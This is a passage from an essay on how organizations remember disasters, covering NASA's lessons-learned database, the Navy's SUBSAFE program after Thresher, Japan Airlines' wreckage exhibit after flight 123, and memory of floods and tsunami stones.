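The managers said they learned mainly from engineering reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues, so the survey's finding that they neglected the database does not show that they failed to learn. GAO objected that lessons seldom pass between centers through conversation, and its figures support this, since managers knew much less about lessons from other centers than about those from their own.

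GAO made seven recommendations, including a manager for all of NASA's work on lessons, a better search tool, more mentoring, rewards for sharing lessons, and measures of whether the effort was working. NASA generally agreed. It had recently spent about $135,000 designing a replacement for the database and then dropped the project. In October 2002, less than four months before Columbia broke up, NASA added an entry to the database titled *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database*, which recorded that projects were not meeting the requirement to submit lessons.

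### The audit of 2012

Ten years after GAO's report, NASA's inspector general found much the same problems. The auditors surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database, but only six of them described it as useful. Twelve had contributed to it. One manager had searched it and found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box." Others considered their projects too unusual for other people's lessons to apply.

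From 2006 through 2009, NASA added 84 lessons, 47 of them from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which builds robotic spacecraft. The Johnson Space Center, which trains astronauts and runs mission control, added six. In 2010 alone, NASA added 94, mainly because the Kennedy Space Center submitted 78 lessons about the shuttle, which was about to retire.

Funding did not explain why some centers produced more lessons than others. Over three years the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and produced 35 lessons, or $2,000 a lesson. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 in the same period and produced five, or $94,000 a lesson, though Glenn spent some of its money on knowledge sharing across the agency. NASA spent $782,000 on the system in 2011.

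The NASA Office of Inspector General partly blamed weaker rules. Until 2007, managers had to submit lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. The policy then changed to require them only at the end, when many of the people who had made the early decisions had moved on. One manager said that recording lessons was in effect unfunded work on projects already short of time and money, and that NASA broke up the team soon after a launch. Only ten of the 28 managers knew they had to contribute lessons, and four of NASA's ten centers lacked the committee that was supposed to handle them.

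Stricter rules might have produced more entries, but the manager who had "checked this box" had followed the rule without learning anything. The survey covered only 28 managers, 11 of them at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had its own process for lessons. It is still better evidence than a count of searches, because the managers reported whether the lessons had helped.

The auditors recommended that NASA write a strategy for managing knowledge, revise two of its policies, and decide whether the database was worth keeping. The chief engineer accepted all four recommendations and promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer. But he had already decided, based on monthly usage figures, that the database was a worthwhile investment. The auditors remained skeptical and kept the recommendation about the database open.

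### The database since then

The database has outlasted the alternatives that NASA staff preferred in 2012. That year, the agency had just discontinued its annual project management conference, which about a fifth of its managers used to attend. NASA's *Publications* now lists *ASK Magazine*, in which engineers told colleagues about their projects, as a past publication. In September 2025, NASA's *Lessons Learned* page still called the database the agency's "principal mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons. According to NASA's *LLIS Data Instructions*, it holds about 2,100 documents, more than twice as many as in 2002.

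NASA now has a chief knowledge officer, as do its centers and main divisions. NASA's *Knowledge Management* offers guides for departing employees, their successors and their supervisors. These guides address staff turnover more directly than a database does. The policy behind this work passed its expiry date in December 2024, but NASA still lists it among its directives, along with several other out-of-date policies.

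On NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2021), Michael Bell, who managed the lessons program, gave an example of the database working. A program manager had asked someone to justify an expensive project. Within half an hour, that person sent back links to lessons about earlier failures and argued that the extra money would prevent them from happening again. The lessons came up before the decision was made because someone who controlled the budget had demanded a reason. When the host asked what stops people from contributing, Bell named lack of time and reluctance to admit mistakes, the same reasons managers had given GAO twenty years earlier.

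Bell has since proposed using artificial intelligence to search the database, recommend entries through a chatbot, and turn them into stories and comics. Better search would address one of the managers' oldest complaints. The stories are less promising. One entry recommends that projects manage flight software requirements through the processes they already use for other requirements. ChatGPT turned this practical advice into a tale that begins "Once upon a time in the vast cosmos" and tells readers to embrace "established wisdom", which an engineer could hardly act on.

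### Two libraries of chemical accidents

European Union law requires national authorities to report any industrial accident above set thresholds, such as one death or €2 million of damage at the site, to the Major Accident Reporting System, known as eMARS. They are also encouraged to report near-misses that hold technical lessons, and countries outside the Union can contribute voluntarily. The system dates from the early 1980s and grew out of the Seveso Directive, which Europe adopted after a chemical plant in Italy released dioxin over the town of Seveso in 1976. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the database and publishes bulletins based on it. Anyone can search the database, but the public entries omit the companies' names.

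No law requires engineers to read eMARS, but the current directive requires the most hazardous sites to submit safety reports that review past accidents involving the same substances and processes and state what the site has done to prevent similar ones. This requirement is stronger than NASA's because a regulator receives the report and can ask what is missing. A company can still copy a list of old accidents into the report without changing anything at the site.

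The Institution of Chemical Engineers, the British professional body that later put Kletz's newsletters online, built its own accident database in the 1990s. Its compilers drew on published accounts and whatever companies chose to share, and the institution sold the result on disk. It eventually stopped updating the database and made the existing records free. Engineers can still use them to learn how a particular type of pump or tank has failed.

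Public bodies maintain eMARS and NASA's database, so neither depends on paying readers. This has kept both available through periods when few people used them. It also means that a library can last for decades without anyone having to show that it is useful.

### Columbia's wreckage and the Day of Remembrance

Kennedy Space Center keeps about 84,500 pieces of the shuttle Columbia on the 16th floor of the building where workers prepared it for launch. NASA originally preserved them for research. According to collectSPACE's *Debris from fallen shuttle has new mission 15 years after tragedy* (2018), NASA had by then lent out material 63 times, mostly for work on how spacecraft withstand reentry. The largest loan, more than half a ton of debris, went to the University of Texas at El Paso.

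In January 2016 NASA also began to use the collection for teaching. Mike Ciannilli, an engineer at Kennedy, had proposed the Apollo, Challenger, Columbia Lessons Learned Program because many of the center's workers had arrived after the shuttle stopped flying. "Apollo" refers to Apollo 1, whose three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967. Ciannilli lengthened staff tours of the Columbia room from 20 minutes to an hour or more and invited engineers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, though the general public cannot visit. For the 50th anniversary of the fire, the program brought in two members of the launch team who had been at their consoles when it happened.

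Ciannilli, who runs the tours, said in NASA's *Lessons Learned Program Covers Past, Focuses on the Future* that visitors "often leave the room a little different than when they arrived." This is his own impression, though he may well be right. The NTSB used the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 for a more technical purpose, teaching students to investigate accidents. The hope at Kennedy is that seeing the debris will make people more careful in jobs that may have little to do with heat shields.

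NASA holds its Day of Remembrance on the fourth Thursday of January. The anniversaries of all three accidents fall between January 27 and February 1 (Hymel, 2026). Unlike a database, which staff must choose to search, the day reaches employees in every kind of job each year. Some of the events address the causes of the accidents as well as the loss. In 2023, NASA's three most senior leaders discussed the accidents and the agency's safety culture with employees at a town hall (NASA, 2023).

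In 2026 NASA's Day of Remembrance fell on January 22, six days before the 40th anniversary of the Challenger accident. Families of the crew gathered at Kennedy, where the daughter of the pilot, Michael Smith, spoke through tears (Newsday, 2026). *NASA's Day of Remembrance Honors Fallen Heroes of Exploration* (Pearlman, 2026) reposted a statement by NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who said that the agency remembers the dead "not to retreat from risk, but to respect it", and that the purpose was to learn and improve. The managers who approved Challenger's launch would probably have agreed with him, because they thought they were respecting the risk, but they needed a reason to doubt their own estimate of it.

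### The Carter Racing exercise

The Carter Racing case is meant to create that doubt. Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, who taught management, wrote it in 1986, and business schools still use it. Students read a few pages about a car racing team that must decide within the hour whether to enter the last race of its season. On national television, a good finish would win a large sponsorship, but an engine failure could ruin the team.

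The engine has failed in seven of the team's 24 races because of a broken gasket. One mechanic suspects cold weather, and today it is about 40°F, colder than at any previous race. The students get a graph of the seven failures, which happened at 53°F to 75°F, and it shows no obvious pattern. The chief mechanic dismisses the worry and says nobody wins a race by staying in the pits.

Most groups vote to race. They usually treat the chance of failure as seven in 24, or 29 percent, and decide that the sponsorship is worth it. The instructor has told them that they can ask for more information, but few ask for the temperatures at the 17 races where the engine held. Those complete the picture:

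| Temperature at the race | Engine failed | Engine held |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 17 |

At 40°F another failure is very likely. The instructor then reveals that the figures come from the shuttle's O-rings, and that the students' vote was equivalent to the decision to launch Challenger.

The exercise reproduces one mistake from the night before the launch, when the participants compared only the flights with damage, but it leaves out others. The racing team loses a race when an engine fails, whereas every shuttle with damaged O-rings had landed safely, which made the damage easier to accept. The students also have no boss or customer pressing them for an answer. Data from the flights without damage would have strengthened the Thiokol engineers' argument, but their managers could still have overruled them.

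### Whether a case changes later decisions

Hiding a case's subject is important because people who know how a story ends find it hard to imagine not knowing. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that one of the four had happened. They rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when what he had told them was false. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as though they did not know the result.

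A student who reads an ordinary case about Challenger notices the cold at once and wonders how anyone could have missed it. The student naturally concludes that the managers were reckless and that a sensible person would have done better. Carter Racing makes this harder to believe, because students have a record of their own vote. But it works only once for each student, and some now arrive knowing the answer because David Epstein described the case in detail in his popular book *Range* (2019).

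Hindsight also affects how people judge decisions that turned out well. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA personnel to assess the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only by luck, depending on the version. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favorably as the successful one and much more favorably than the one whose mission failed. Teaching only disasters may encourage students to judge decisions by their outcomes. If a case showed the same bad decision doing no harm, they would have to judge the decision itself.

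The vote in Carter Racing shows how students decide before the lesson, but not whether they decide better afterwards. To test that, an instructor would have to give them another disguised problem months later and compare them with students who had never done the exercise.

Laboratory research suggests that many would not make the connection. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Only about 10 percent of people solved the problem unaided. About 30 percent solved it after reading a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When people were told that the story might help, about three quarters solved it. Most could use the story,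 but many did not think of it without a prompt. Similarly, ICI's staff knew about the ethylene explosion but did not see what it had to do with hydrogen.

Comparing cases seems to help students apply what they learn. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) gave management students two negotiation cases that illustrated the same principle. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in their own negotiation as those who studied each case separately. This supports teaching Challenger alongside Columbia, since a student who sees what the O-rings and foam had in common has a better chance of recognizing a third example. But the students negotiated soon after the lesson, and an engineer may need to remember Challenger for twenty years.

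NASA now teaches one of its own decisions as a success. During a shuttle flight in November 2008, a piece broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas. The next flight, STS-119, was due in February and carried parts for the space station, so managers were under pressure to launch on time. Engineers did not yet know how much damage another broken valve might do. Managers listened to them for more than 12 hours at a review on February 20, declined to approve the launch, and let the shuttle fly in March after further tests. Bell's presentation includes a comic that compares the pressure on these managers with the pressure before Challenger and Columbia. The managers had clearly learned something from the earlier accidents. But many of them had lived through the loss of Columbia six years before, and NASA had since changed how its reviews handled dissent, so their decision is weak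 evidence of what a course or a tour can do for people who were not there.

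## Yearly training built on an organization's own disaster

Many of the managers who delayed STS-119 remembered Columbia, but after decades without a disaster, an organization has almost nobody left who remembers one. The US Navy and Japan Airlines both require staff to learn about a disaster from before their time. People who work on the Navy's submarines listen to a recording of a hull collapsing, and recruits at the airline tour the wreckage of a jumbo jet. The Navy also requires written proof of safe work before a submarine goes to sea, while the airline relies more on the visit's emotional effect.

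### Thresher's pipe joints

The submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) explains to Congress what the Navy thinks happened.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of those joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost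 propulsion. Compressed air should have forced the water out of the ballast tanks and brought Thresher up, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

The shipyard therefore had evidence of bad joints before the dive. *Lessons From the Loss of USS Thresher (SSN 593)*, from the submarine builder Electric Boat, lists schedule pressure, weak quality assurance and a lack of approved documentation among the contributing factors that the court of inquiry identified.

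### What the Navy certifies

The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after Thresher sank. The program aims to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors. Everything needed for SUBSAFE's two aims, from the hull to the ballast system, falls within what the Navy calls the SUBSAFE certification boundary, where stricter rules apply.

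Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers must leave a signed record of each job, such as a weld form or a pressure test result, certifying that they met the requirements. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy will not certify a submarine without them, however skilled the workers or good the result. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, they can trace metal as far back as the quarry that supplied it.

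Suppose a mechanic replaces a valve on a seawater pipe when a submarine is twenty years old. The job needs formal authorization because it disturbs something the Navy has already certified. The valve must come with papers showing what it is made of. The mechanic signs for the installation, someone tests it and signs for the test, and an independent reviewer checks the file. If a form is missing, the submarine loses its certified condition, even if the valve is perfect. The process works even if the mechanic knows nothing about Thresher. A manager who thinks a step is a waste of time can't simply drop it, as the manager in the imaginary chemical plant did with the twenty-minute rule.

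### Who can stop a certification

Program managers are responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, so SUBSAFE gives the technical decisions to other people. Engineers with a formal warrant for their specialty set the standards, and only they can approve an exception. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the work. The program manager presents the evidence for certification to representatives of the other two groups, and any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. The Navy holds this review before a submarine's sea trials and again before allowing unrestricted operations. At NASA, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters.

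SUBSAFE has used audits since 1963. In one type, auditors inspect a sample of the work on a particular submarine and the records behind it. In the other, they examine how private shipyards, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters work in general.

The Navy still grew careless. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a full evaluation of the program, and in September 1985 it made the safety office independent. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or malfunctioned. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the program, with more urgency after NASA lost Challenger in January 1986. They found complacency "fostered by past success", and people who had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. About two decades after Thresher sank, the Navy had forgotten some of what it had learned, even with a compulsory certificate. But its own audits and review revealed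 the decline before it had lost a certified submarine.

### A recording of a collapsing hull

NAVSEA requires annual training based on the loss of Thresher. Staff watch a video about the submarine and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training also covers Challenger. Sullivan said that such reminders continually renew the Navy's safety culture, but he gave no measurement of their effect.

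NASA had begun to study SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia. NASA and the Navy started exchanging information in August 2002, and 40 people from NAVSEA were at the Kennedy Space Center for briefings the week Columbia took off. In May 2003 the Navy's nuclear propulsion organization hosted 45 senior NASA managers for a seminar on the decision to launch Challenger.

Taylor (2018) reports in *Combating the Curse of Complacency* that Joe Yurso, the watch officer at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard when Thresher sank, described that day to engineers and planners at another shipyard 55 years later. First-hand accounts were dwindling by the memorial service of April 2026, according to the military news service DVIDS (2026).

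Electric Boat has tried to make the lesson personal for people who will never meet a witness. *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), its anniversary message to employees, begins with a recent explosion aboard the submarine USS Louisiana that seriously injured two people during a routine air test. The company asks readers to imagine that they worked on the equipment that failed, and then to think of the workers at Portsmouth, who wondered for years whether Thresher had sunk because of something they did. This gives readers the kind of prompt that Gick and Holyoak's subjects needed before they could use a story.

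### Sixteen losses before, one after

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified in 2003, it had lost one more, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 13. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and NAVSEA says no certified submarine has been lost at sea.

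Chance is a very poor explanation for a drop from 13 to one, but other things changed besides SUBSAFE. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine any navy lost, so the earlier losses were older types of boat, some designed before the First World War. The earlier period also includes both world wars, when navies built submarines and trained crews in a hurry. And the 16 losses had various causes, whereas SUBSAFE deals with flooding and recovery. Sullivan said the program would not have prevented whatever sank Scorpion. The same may be true of some of the 16, and if so, SUBSAFE is not the reason such losses became rarer.

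A fairer comparison would count floodings per submarine per year in service, including those the crew survived. The total number of losses also can't separate the effects of the program's parts. The safety office became independent only in 1985, so its independence can't explain why no certified submarine was lost in the 22 years before that. In 1963 a shipyard could find one joint in seven substandard in a small sample and still send the submarine to sea. The best reason to believe in SUBSAFE is that it would have required approval for that decision from someone not responsible for the schedule.

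### The repair behind flight 123

On August 12, 1985, Japan Airlines flight 123, a Boeing 747 flying from Tokyo to Osaka, crashed into a mountain ridge in Gunma Prefecture. The crash killed 520 of the 524 people on board, more than any other single-aircraft accident.

Seven years earlier, the airplane had struck its tail on the runway at Osaka and damaged the rear pressure bulkhead, the dome that closes off the pressurized cabin. A Boeing team replaced the lower half of the bulkhead, but the new half didn't overlap the upper half enough. According to Rosenkrans (2009), in *Precious Lives (Expanded Version)*, Boeing designed a splice plate to bridge the joint, and Japan Airlines and the aviation authorities approved it. The team installed the plate in two pieces instead of one, so the middle row of rivets alone had to carry a load that a continuous plate would have spread over more than one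 row.

Each time the cabin was pressurized, tiny cracks around those rivet holes grew a little. On the 12,319th flight after the repair, the bulkhead burst. The escaping air blew off more than half of the vertical tail fin, and the airplane lost the fluid from all four hydraulic systems. The pilots could steer only by varying engine power, and they kept the airplane flying for 32 minutes.

Boeing told the airline within three weeks that its own repair had been faulty. But the International Federation of Airworthiness' *Woman whose husband died in 1985 plane crash advocates safety* notes that the official inquiry also found shortcomings in the airline's inspections. Harbison's *Japan Airlines Embraces SAFETY FIRST (AND ALWAYS)* reports that Boeing had advised that visual checks would be enough, but that the cracks were where nobody could see them.

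### Twenty years in a warehouse

In December 1985 Japan Airlines made "absolute safety" its highest management policy. It used the bulkhead and the flight recorders in courses for maintenance technicians, but packed other wreckage away in a parts warehouse. Some bereaved families asked the company to exhibit the wreckage so that its employees would learn from it, but the airline did not do so for more than 20 years.

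Masato Mukoyama, a safety specialist who joined the airline in 1987, told Harbison that management had been determined to protect the company's reputation. In the years that followed, top managers said too little about safety and seemed to care mainly about punctuality. Then human error caused four incidents within four months, and in March 2005 the transport ministry ordered the airline to improve its operations. The airline appointed five outside advisers under Kunio Yanagida, a writer on aviation and disasters. They recommended displaying the wreckage, and the chief executive, Toshiyuki Shinmachi, agreed.

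The center opened near Haneda Airport in Tokyo on April 24, 2006. According to Japan Airlines' *JAL Opens Safety Promotion Center To Promote Safety Awareness* (2006), it was part of a new safety division that the company set up that month. The exhibition was therefore a response to the airline's mistakes in 2005, almost 20 years after the crash whose wreckage it displays.

### Inside the Safety Promotion Center

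A wall display traces the last flight, with the pilots' words printed along its path. Visitors can look closely at the two halves of the bulkhead and see where the rivets gave way. Glass cases hold belongings whose owners nobody could identify, including five watches that stopped at 6:56 p.m., the time of the crash. Visitors can also see farewell notes that passengers wrote as the airplane shook, and a notebook with a flight attendant's draft of an announcement for an emergency landing.

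All new employees have to take the tour. By late 2009, about 70 percent of the company's 50,000 employees had taken it. Every pilot and flight attendant went during 2008. The airline also ran a two-day course that included a trip to places outside Tokyo connected with the crash. Japan's aviation regulator also sends staff to the center and has them climb to the crash site and pray at the victims' markers, according to *Activities to Foster Positive Safety Culture* (2024), a paper Japan presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

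Yanagida wanted staff to judge like professionals while feeling some of what a victim's family would feel. One maintenance technician wrote that he had thought his job was to look after a machine, and realized at the center that it was to protect people's lives. The tour originally ended with the victims' belongings, but some employees said it might destroy their confidence to do their jobs. In January 2008 the airline added a second room, about accidents in which people's actions had limited the harm.

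Yutaka Kanasaki, the center's director in 2009, was a junior technician on the night of the crash, waiting at Haneda for the damaged airplane to return. The next day he sketched wreckage that had drifted toward the shore and faxed the drawings to specialists. By 2009, he told Rosenkrans, 90 percent of the employees had never experienced an accident. An undated sheet from Japan's transport ministry, written after 2015, reports that about 95 percent had joined since the crash. The share is probably higher now, because someone who started work at 22 in 1985 would be 63 in 2026.

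According to the ministry's sheet, employees have made about 115,000 visits. As evidence of the visits' effect, the sheet describes the safety pledges that employees write after the tour. The pledges show that the visit moves people, but employees write them immediately afterwards, for the airline to display.

### Forty years after the crash

In 2025, for the 40th anniversary of the crash of flight 123, Japan Airlines arranged for new maintenance staff to meet Machiko Taniguchi, 77, whose husband died on the flight. As the airplane shook, he had scribbled a note asking her to take good care of their children. On July 9, about 150 recruits listened as she read a picture book she had written about the family. "The safety of the skies rests on your eyes and your hands," she told them. She had hoped for years to speak to the airline's mechanics.

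The Standard's *Families mourn 40 years since deadly Japan Airlines crash* reports that hundreds of people climbed to the crash site on August 12, 2025. In May, a former Japan Airlines captain had guided a group from a federation of aviation unions up to the site. The group's report, 航空安全推進連絡会議's *御巣鷹慰霊訪問記 2025* (2025), notes that air traffic controllers who began training in the year of the crash were reaching retirement.

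A year later, the airline posted no memorial message on its Facebook page on the anniversary, for the first time since 2013. According to 工藤's *日航機事故の追悼メッセージ、JAL公式Facebookで途絶える 「開設15年」で運用方針見直し* (2026), the company said it was reviewing how it used the page and thought it important to communicate about safety every day. The missing post is weak evidence of a wider change, since the airline's president, Mitsuko Tottori, was still due to attend the ceremony at the foot of the mountain, according to Jiji Press' *JAL Jet Crash Victims Remembered on 41st Anniversary* (2026).

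### Drinking before flights

The airline wants the center to strengthen its employees' general sense of responsibility, so their behavior in matters other than repairs is a reasonable test of the center's effect. In *事業改善命令に対する改善措置について*, its January 2019 reply to a government order, Japan Airlines admitted that it had treated drinking by pilots as a matter of personal discipline, not safety. It had assumed that pilots who obeyed the rule against drinking in the 12 hours before duty would be fit to fly. New breath detectors at Japanese airports had caught several people, but the airline did not hurry to install them abroad.

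On November 30, 2024, two Japan Airlines captains drank more than the rules allowed in Melbourne, Australia. Jiji Press' *日航、鳥取社長ら5人処分 機長飲酒問題で監督強化へ* (2025) reports that a test the following morning detected alcohol, but the company decided that the reading was probably false, delayed the flight by about three hours and let both men fly it. The captains confessed on December 3. The next day, executives met and concluded that they did not need to tell the transport ministry, and the company reported the case only after the chairman, Yuji Akasaka, intervened. The ministry formally recommended that the company improve. Akasaka and the president, Mitsuko Tottori, took a 30 percent pay cut for two months, and Akasaka lost his role as the executive in charge of safety.

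The airline promised closer supervision of heavy drinkers. In August 2025, about two weeks after the 40th anniversary, a 64-year-old captain broke the alcohol limit in Honolulu the day before he was due to fly. He drank three bottles of beer, according to Jiji Press' *JAL to Face Stern Warning Over Pilot Drinking Scandal* (2025). Japan Airlines' *Administrative Guidance (Administrative Warning) Regarding Alcohol-Related Misconduct of Cockpit Crew* (2025) gives the ministry's view that the company had not done enough to raise safety awareness among its employees.

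The ministry made nearly the same complaint in June 2026, when it reprimanded the airline again. Two flight attendants had drunk the day before a flight from Hiroshima and lied about it to the company's investigators, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pay cut for Japan Airlines boss after crew members hid preflight drinking* (2026). The company fired the senior attendant, suspended the other and cut Tottori's pay again.

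All five had very probably seen the wreckage, because every pilot and flight attendant visited it in 2008 and the tour is compulsory for people who have joined since. The tour evidently did not stop them from drinking, or two of them from lying.

Five people out of thousands are too few to give a rate, however, and stricter testing will uncover more cases even if crews drink less. None of these cases led to a crash. *アルコール管理に関する IFALPA レターを航空局に提出* (2026), from the pilots' association ALPA Japan, passes on the international pilots' federation's argument that prevention, support and rehabilitation work better than punishment. If some of these pilots were dependent on alcohol, it is unreasonable to expect a museum to cure them. The executives' decision in December 2024 to keep a safety problem from the regulator is harder to excuse, because they were sober when they made it.

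Other evidence is mixed. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in *JAL* (2024) that the results of the airline's own safety culture surveys fell short of its expectations, differed between divisions and did not improve in some areas. In April 2026, ANA, a rival with a similar center, received an official recommendation over improper maintenance, according to its safety report.

On January 2, 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus landing at Haneda hit a coast guard airplane on the runway. Five of the six people in the smaller airplane died. Everyone aboard the burning Airbus escaped, even though only three evacuation slides were safe to use and the announcement system had failed. Harbison credits excellent training and the airline's commitment to safety. But the crew had practiced evacuations and the passengers left their bags behind, so the visit to the center may have contributed little.

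The airline had eight fatal accidents up to and including flight 123, and no passenger has died in a crash of one of its airplanes since. The Navy's record shows a similar contrast. But the airline had already gone more than 20 years without a passenger dying in a crash when it opened the center, so its accident record cannot establish whether the center has helped prevent crashes.

### The breath test and the weld form

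If a submariner or shipyard worker forgets Thresher, a missing form will still delay the submarine. The tour at Haneda has no such consequence, so a pilot who has forgotten flight 123 can keep flying if he passes the ordinary checks. Those checks include a breath test, a form of objective evidence. The test worked in Melbourne, but the company explained the result away and let the captains fly. Under the Navy's system, a manager with a schedule to keep could not have dismissed the result unless someone independent agreed.

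An airline can't copy all of SUBSAFE. The Navy spends heavily to certify equipment on a small number of vessels against two dangers it understands well, but an airline can't certify that a flight attendant will tell the truth. It could, however, give the decision about a positive breath test to someone who isn't responsible for the departure, and require that person to report it to the ministry.

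The Navy's forms depend on honest signatures. One of the questions in Electric Boat's message about the Louisiana is "Was work signed for that was not complete?" An auditor who checks a sample will miss some false signatures. The recording of a collapsing hull is played every year for workers who could sign for an unfinished job when no one else is there.

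## Memorials and anniversaries for the public

The Navy and Japan Airlines can order their staff to learn about a disaster, but public memorials depend on people choosing to read a stone or attend a ceremony. People remember the dead on Bhopal's anniversary and NASA's Day of Remembrance, but floods and tsunamis are a better test of whether commemoration changes behavior, because they recur in the same places.

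### Seven floods on the Vltava

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied whether people's memory of floods affected where they chose to build. They picked seven extreme floods (1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845) on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. All but one were larger than a flood expected once in a hundred years. They then examined 1,293 towns and villages founded in what is now the Czech Republic in the 25 years before each flood or the 50 years after it. They took the founding dates from written records and checked them against archaeological finds.

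The researchers measured each settlement's height above the water by finding the nearest point on a river or stream and subtracting its elevation from that of the historic center. A village at 300 meters above sea level beside a stream at 290 meters therefore counts as 10 meters up. They also placed imaginary villages at random on the unoccupied land, 99 times for each period, and found that real founders nearly always chose lower sites than chance would have given them, because people wanted to live near water.

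In the 25 years after a flood, founders of villages built on higher ground than in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years they returned to about the old height, and the researchers found no further change over two more generations. Fanta and colleagues conclude that caution lasts as long as living witnesses can pass it on. They call it a myth that knowledge of a distant event passes from generation to generation. Still, 25 years is several times longer than the effect of a death that Madsen found in American coal mines, where witnesses leave much faster than villagers die.

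### Other reasons to go back to the river

People may have remembered the floods and moved back anyway. A village needs water every day, and an extreme flood came once in several generations, so a founder who knew the risk could reasonably accept it. The first generation may also have taken the best high sites, leaving lower ground for the second. Fanta and colleagues raise the possibility that people knowingly accepted the risk, and they attribute some of the later building in flood zones to a shortage of safe land.

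The control group is a bigger problem. The researchers used the rest of the Czech Republic for comparison, expecting a weaker response there, but the rise in height after a flood was larger outside the Vltava basin than inside it. Their explanation is that many of these floods hit much of Central Europe. That may be right, but then the study has no unflooded region to show what founders would have done without a flood.

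A second measure gave less support. The researchers checked whether 252 settlements in mapped valleys lay inside the modern hundred-year flood zone. The share that did was not significantly different before and after floods, although the two trends diverged over the centuries as building in the flood zones increased before the later floods. Most of the settlements also date from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, so the results depend heavily on the last three floods. The study is good evidence that caution about building sites did not last, but weaker evidence that forgetting was the reason.

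The same doubt applies to a modern comparison. The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague reports that The Economist connected the study with New Orleans, where the governor vowed after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 that nothing like it would happen again. Forty years later, Hurricane Katrina killed 1,800 people. This doesn't show that the city had forgotten Betsy, because Congress had authorized new levees and floodwalls after that storm, and they were still unfinished when Katrina broke through them.

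### Stones that mourn and stones that instruct

Tsunamis devastated the Sanriku coast of northeastern Japan in 1896 and 1933, and survivors put up stones after both. 目時 spent fifteen years locating them for Iwate's prefectural museum and reports the results in *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture* (2026). The surviving stones include 91 memorials to the dead, 105 commemorative stones, which often record the damage and give advice, and 31 plain markers showing how far the water came.

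Over time, people built fewer memorials to the dead and more commemorative stones. Between the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 they put up 40 memorials and 18 stones, counting only those with a known date. From 1933 until the next major tsunami, in 1960, they put up six memorials and 55 stones. The Tokyo Asahi newspaper used part of the donations it had collected for the victims to pay for stones, and the prefecture advised towns to set them on the line the water had reached. The advice on the stones also became easier to read. The folklorist Kunio Yanagita had complained that nobody stopped any more at the 1896 monuments, which carried laments in literary Chinese. A stone from 1940 in the village of Tanohata has five short rules in local speech, including one to gather on high ground after an earthquake.

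A stone that marks how far an earlier tsunami reached is a poor guide to safety if the next one is bigger. Of the 34 such stones that still exist, only eight were neither flooded nor damaged in 2011. Anyone who had climbed only as far as one of the others would probably not have been safe. Road builders and others had also moved some stones, including six of these markers, which may therefore no longer show where the water stopped.

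Residents look after memorials to the dead much better than instructional stones. In August 2023, during the Bon festival, when Japanese families honor their dead, 目時 visited 250 tsunami monuments and found offerings such as flowers, incense or food at 55. At 42 of these, the offerings were clearly for that year's festival. Only eight of the 42 were commemorative stones, and none was a waterline marker. One resident did not know what the local stone was about but prayed there at Bon because the inscription called it a memorial. Mourning gives people a reason to return every year, though they may not learn anything about tsunamis.

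### Aneyoshi and Yoshihama

The most famous of these stones is at Aneyoshi, a hamlet that the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 both destroyed. It is inscribed with a warning not to build houses below that point. For about 80 years nobody did, and in 2011 the hamlet escaped the tsunami. Its residents remembered the danger for much longer than those of the Czech villages did.

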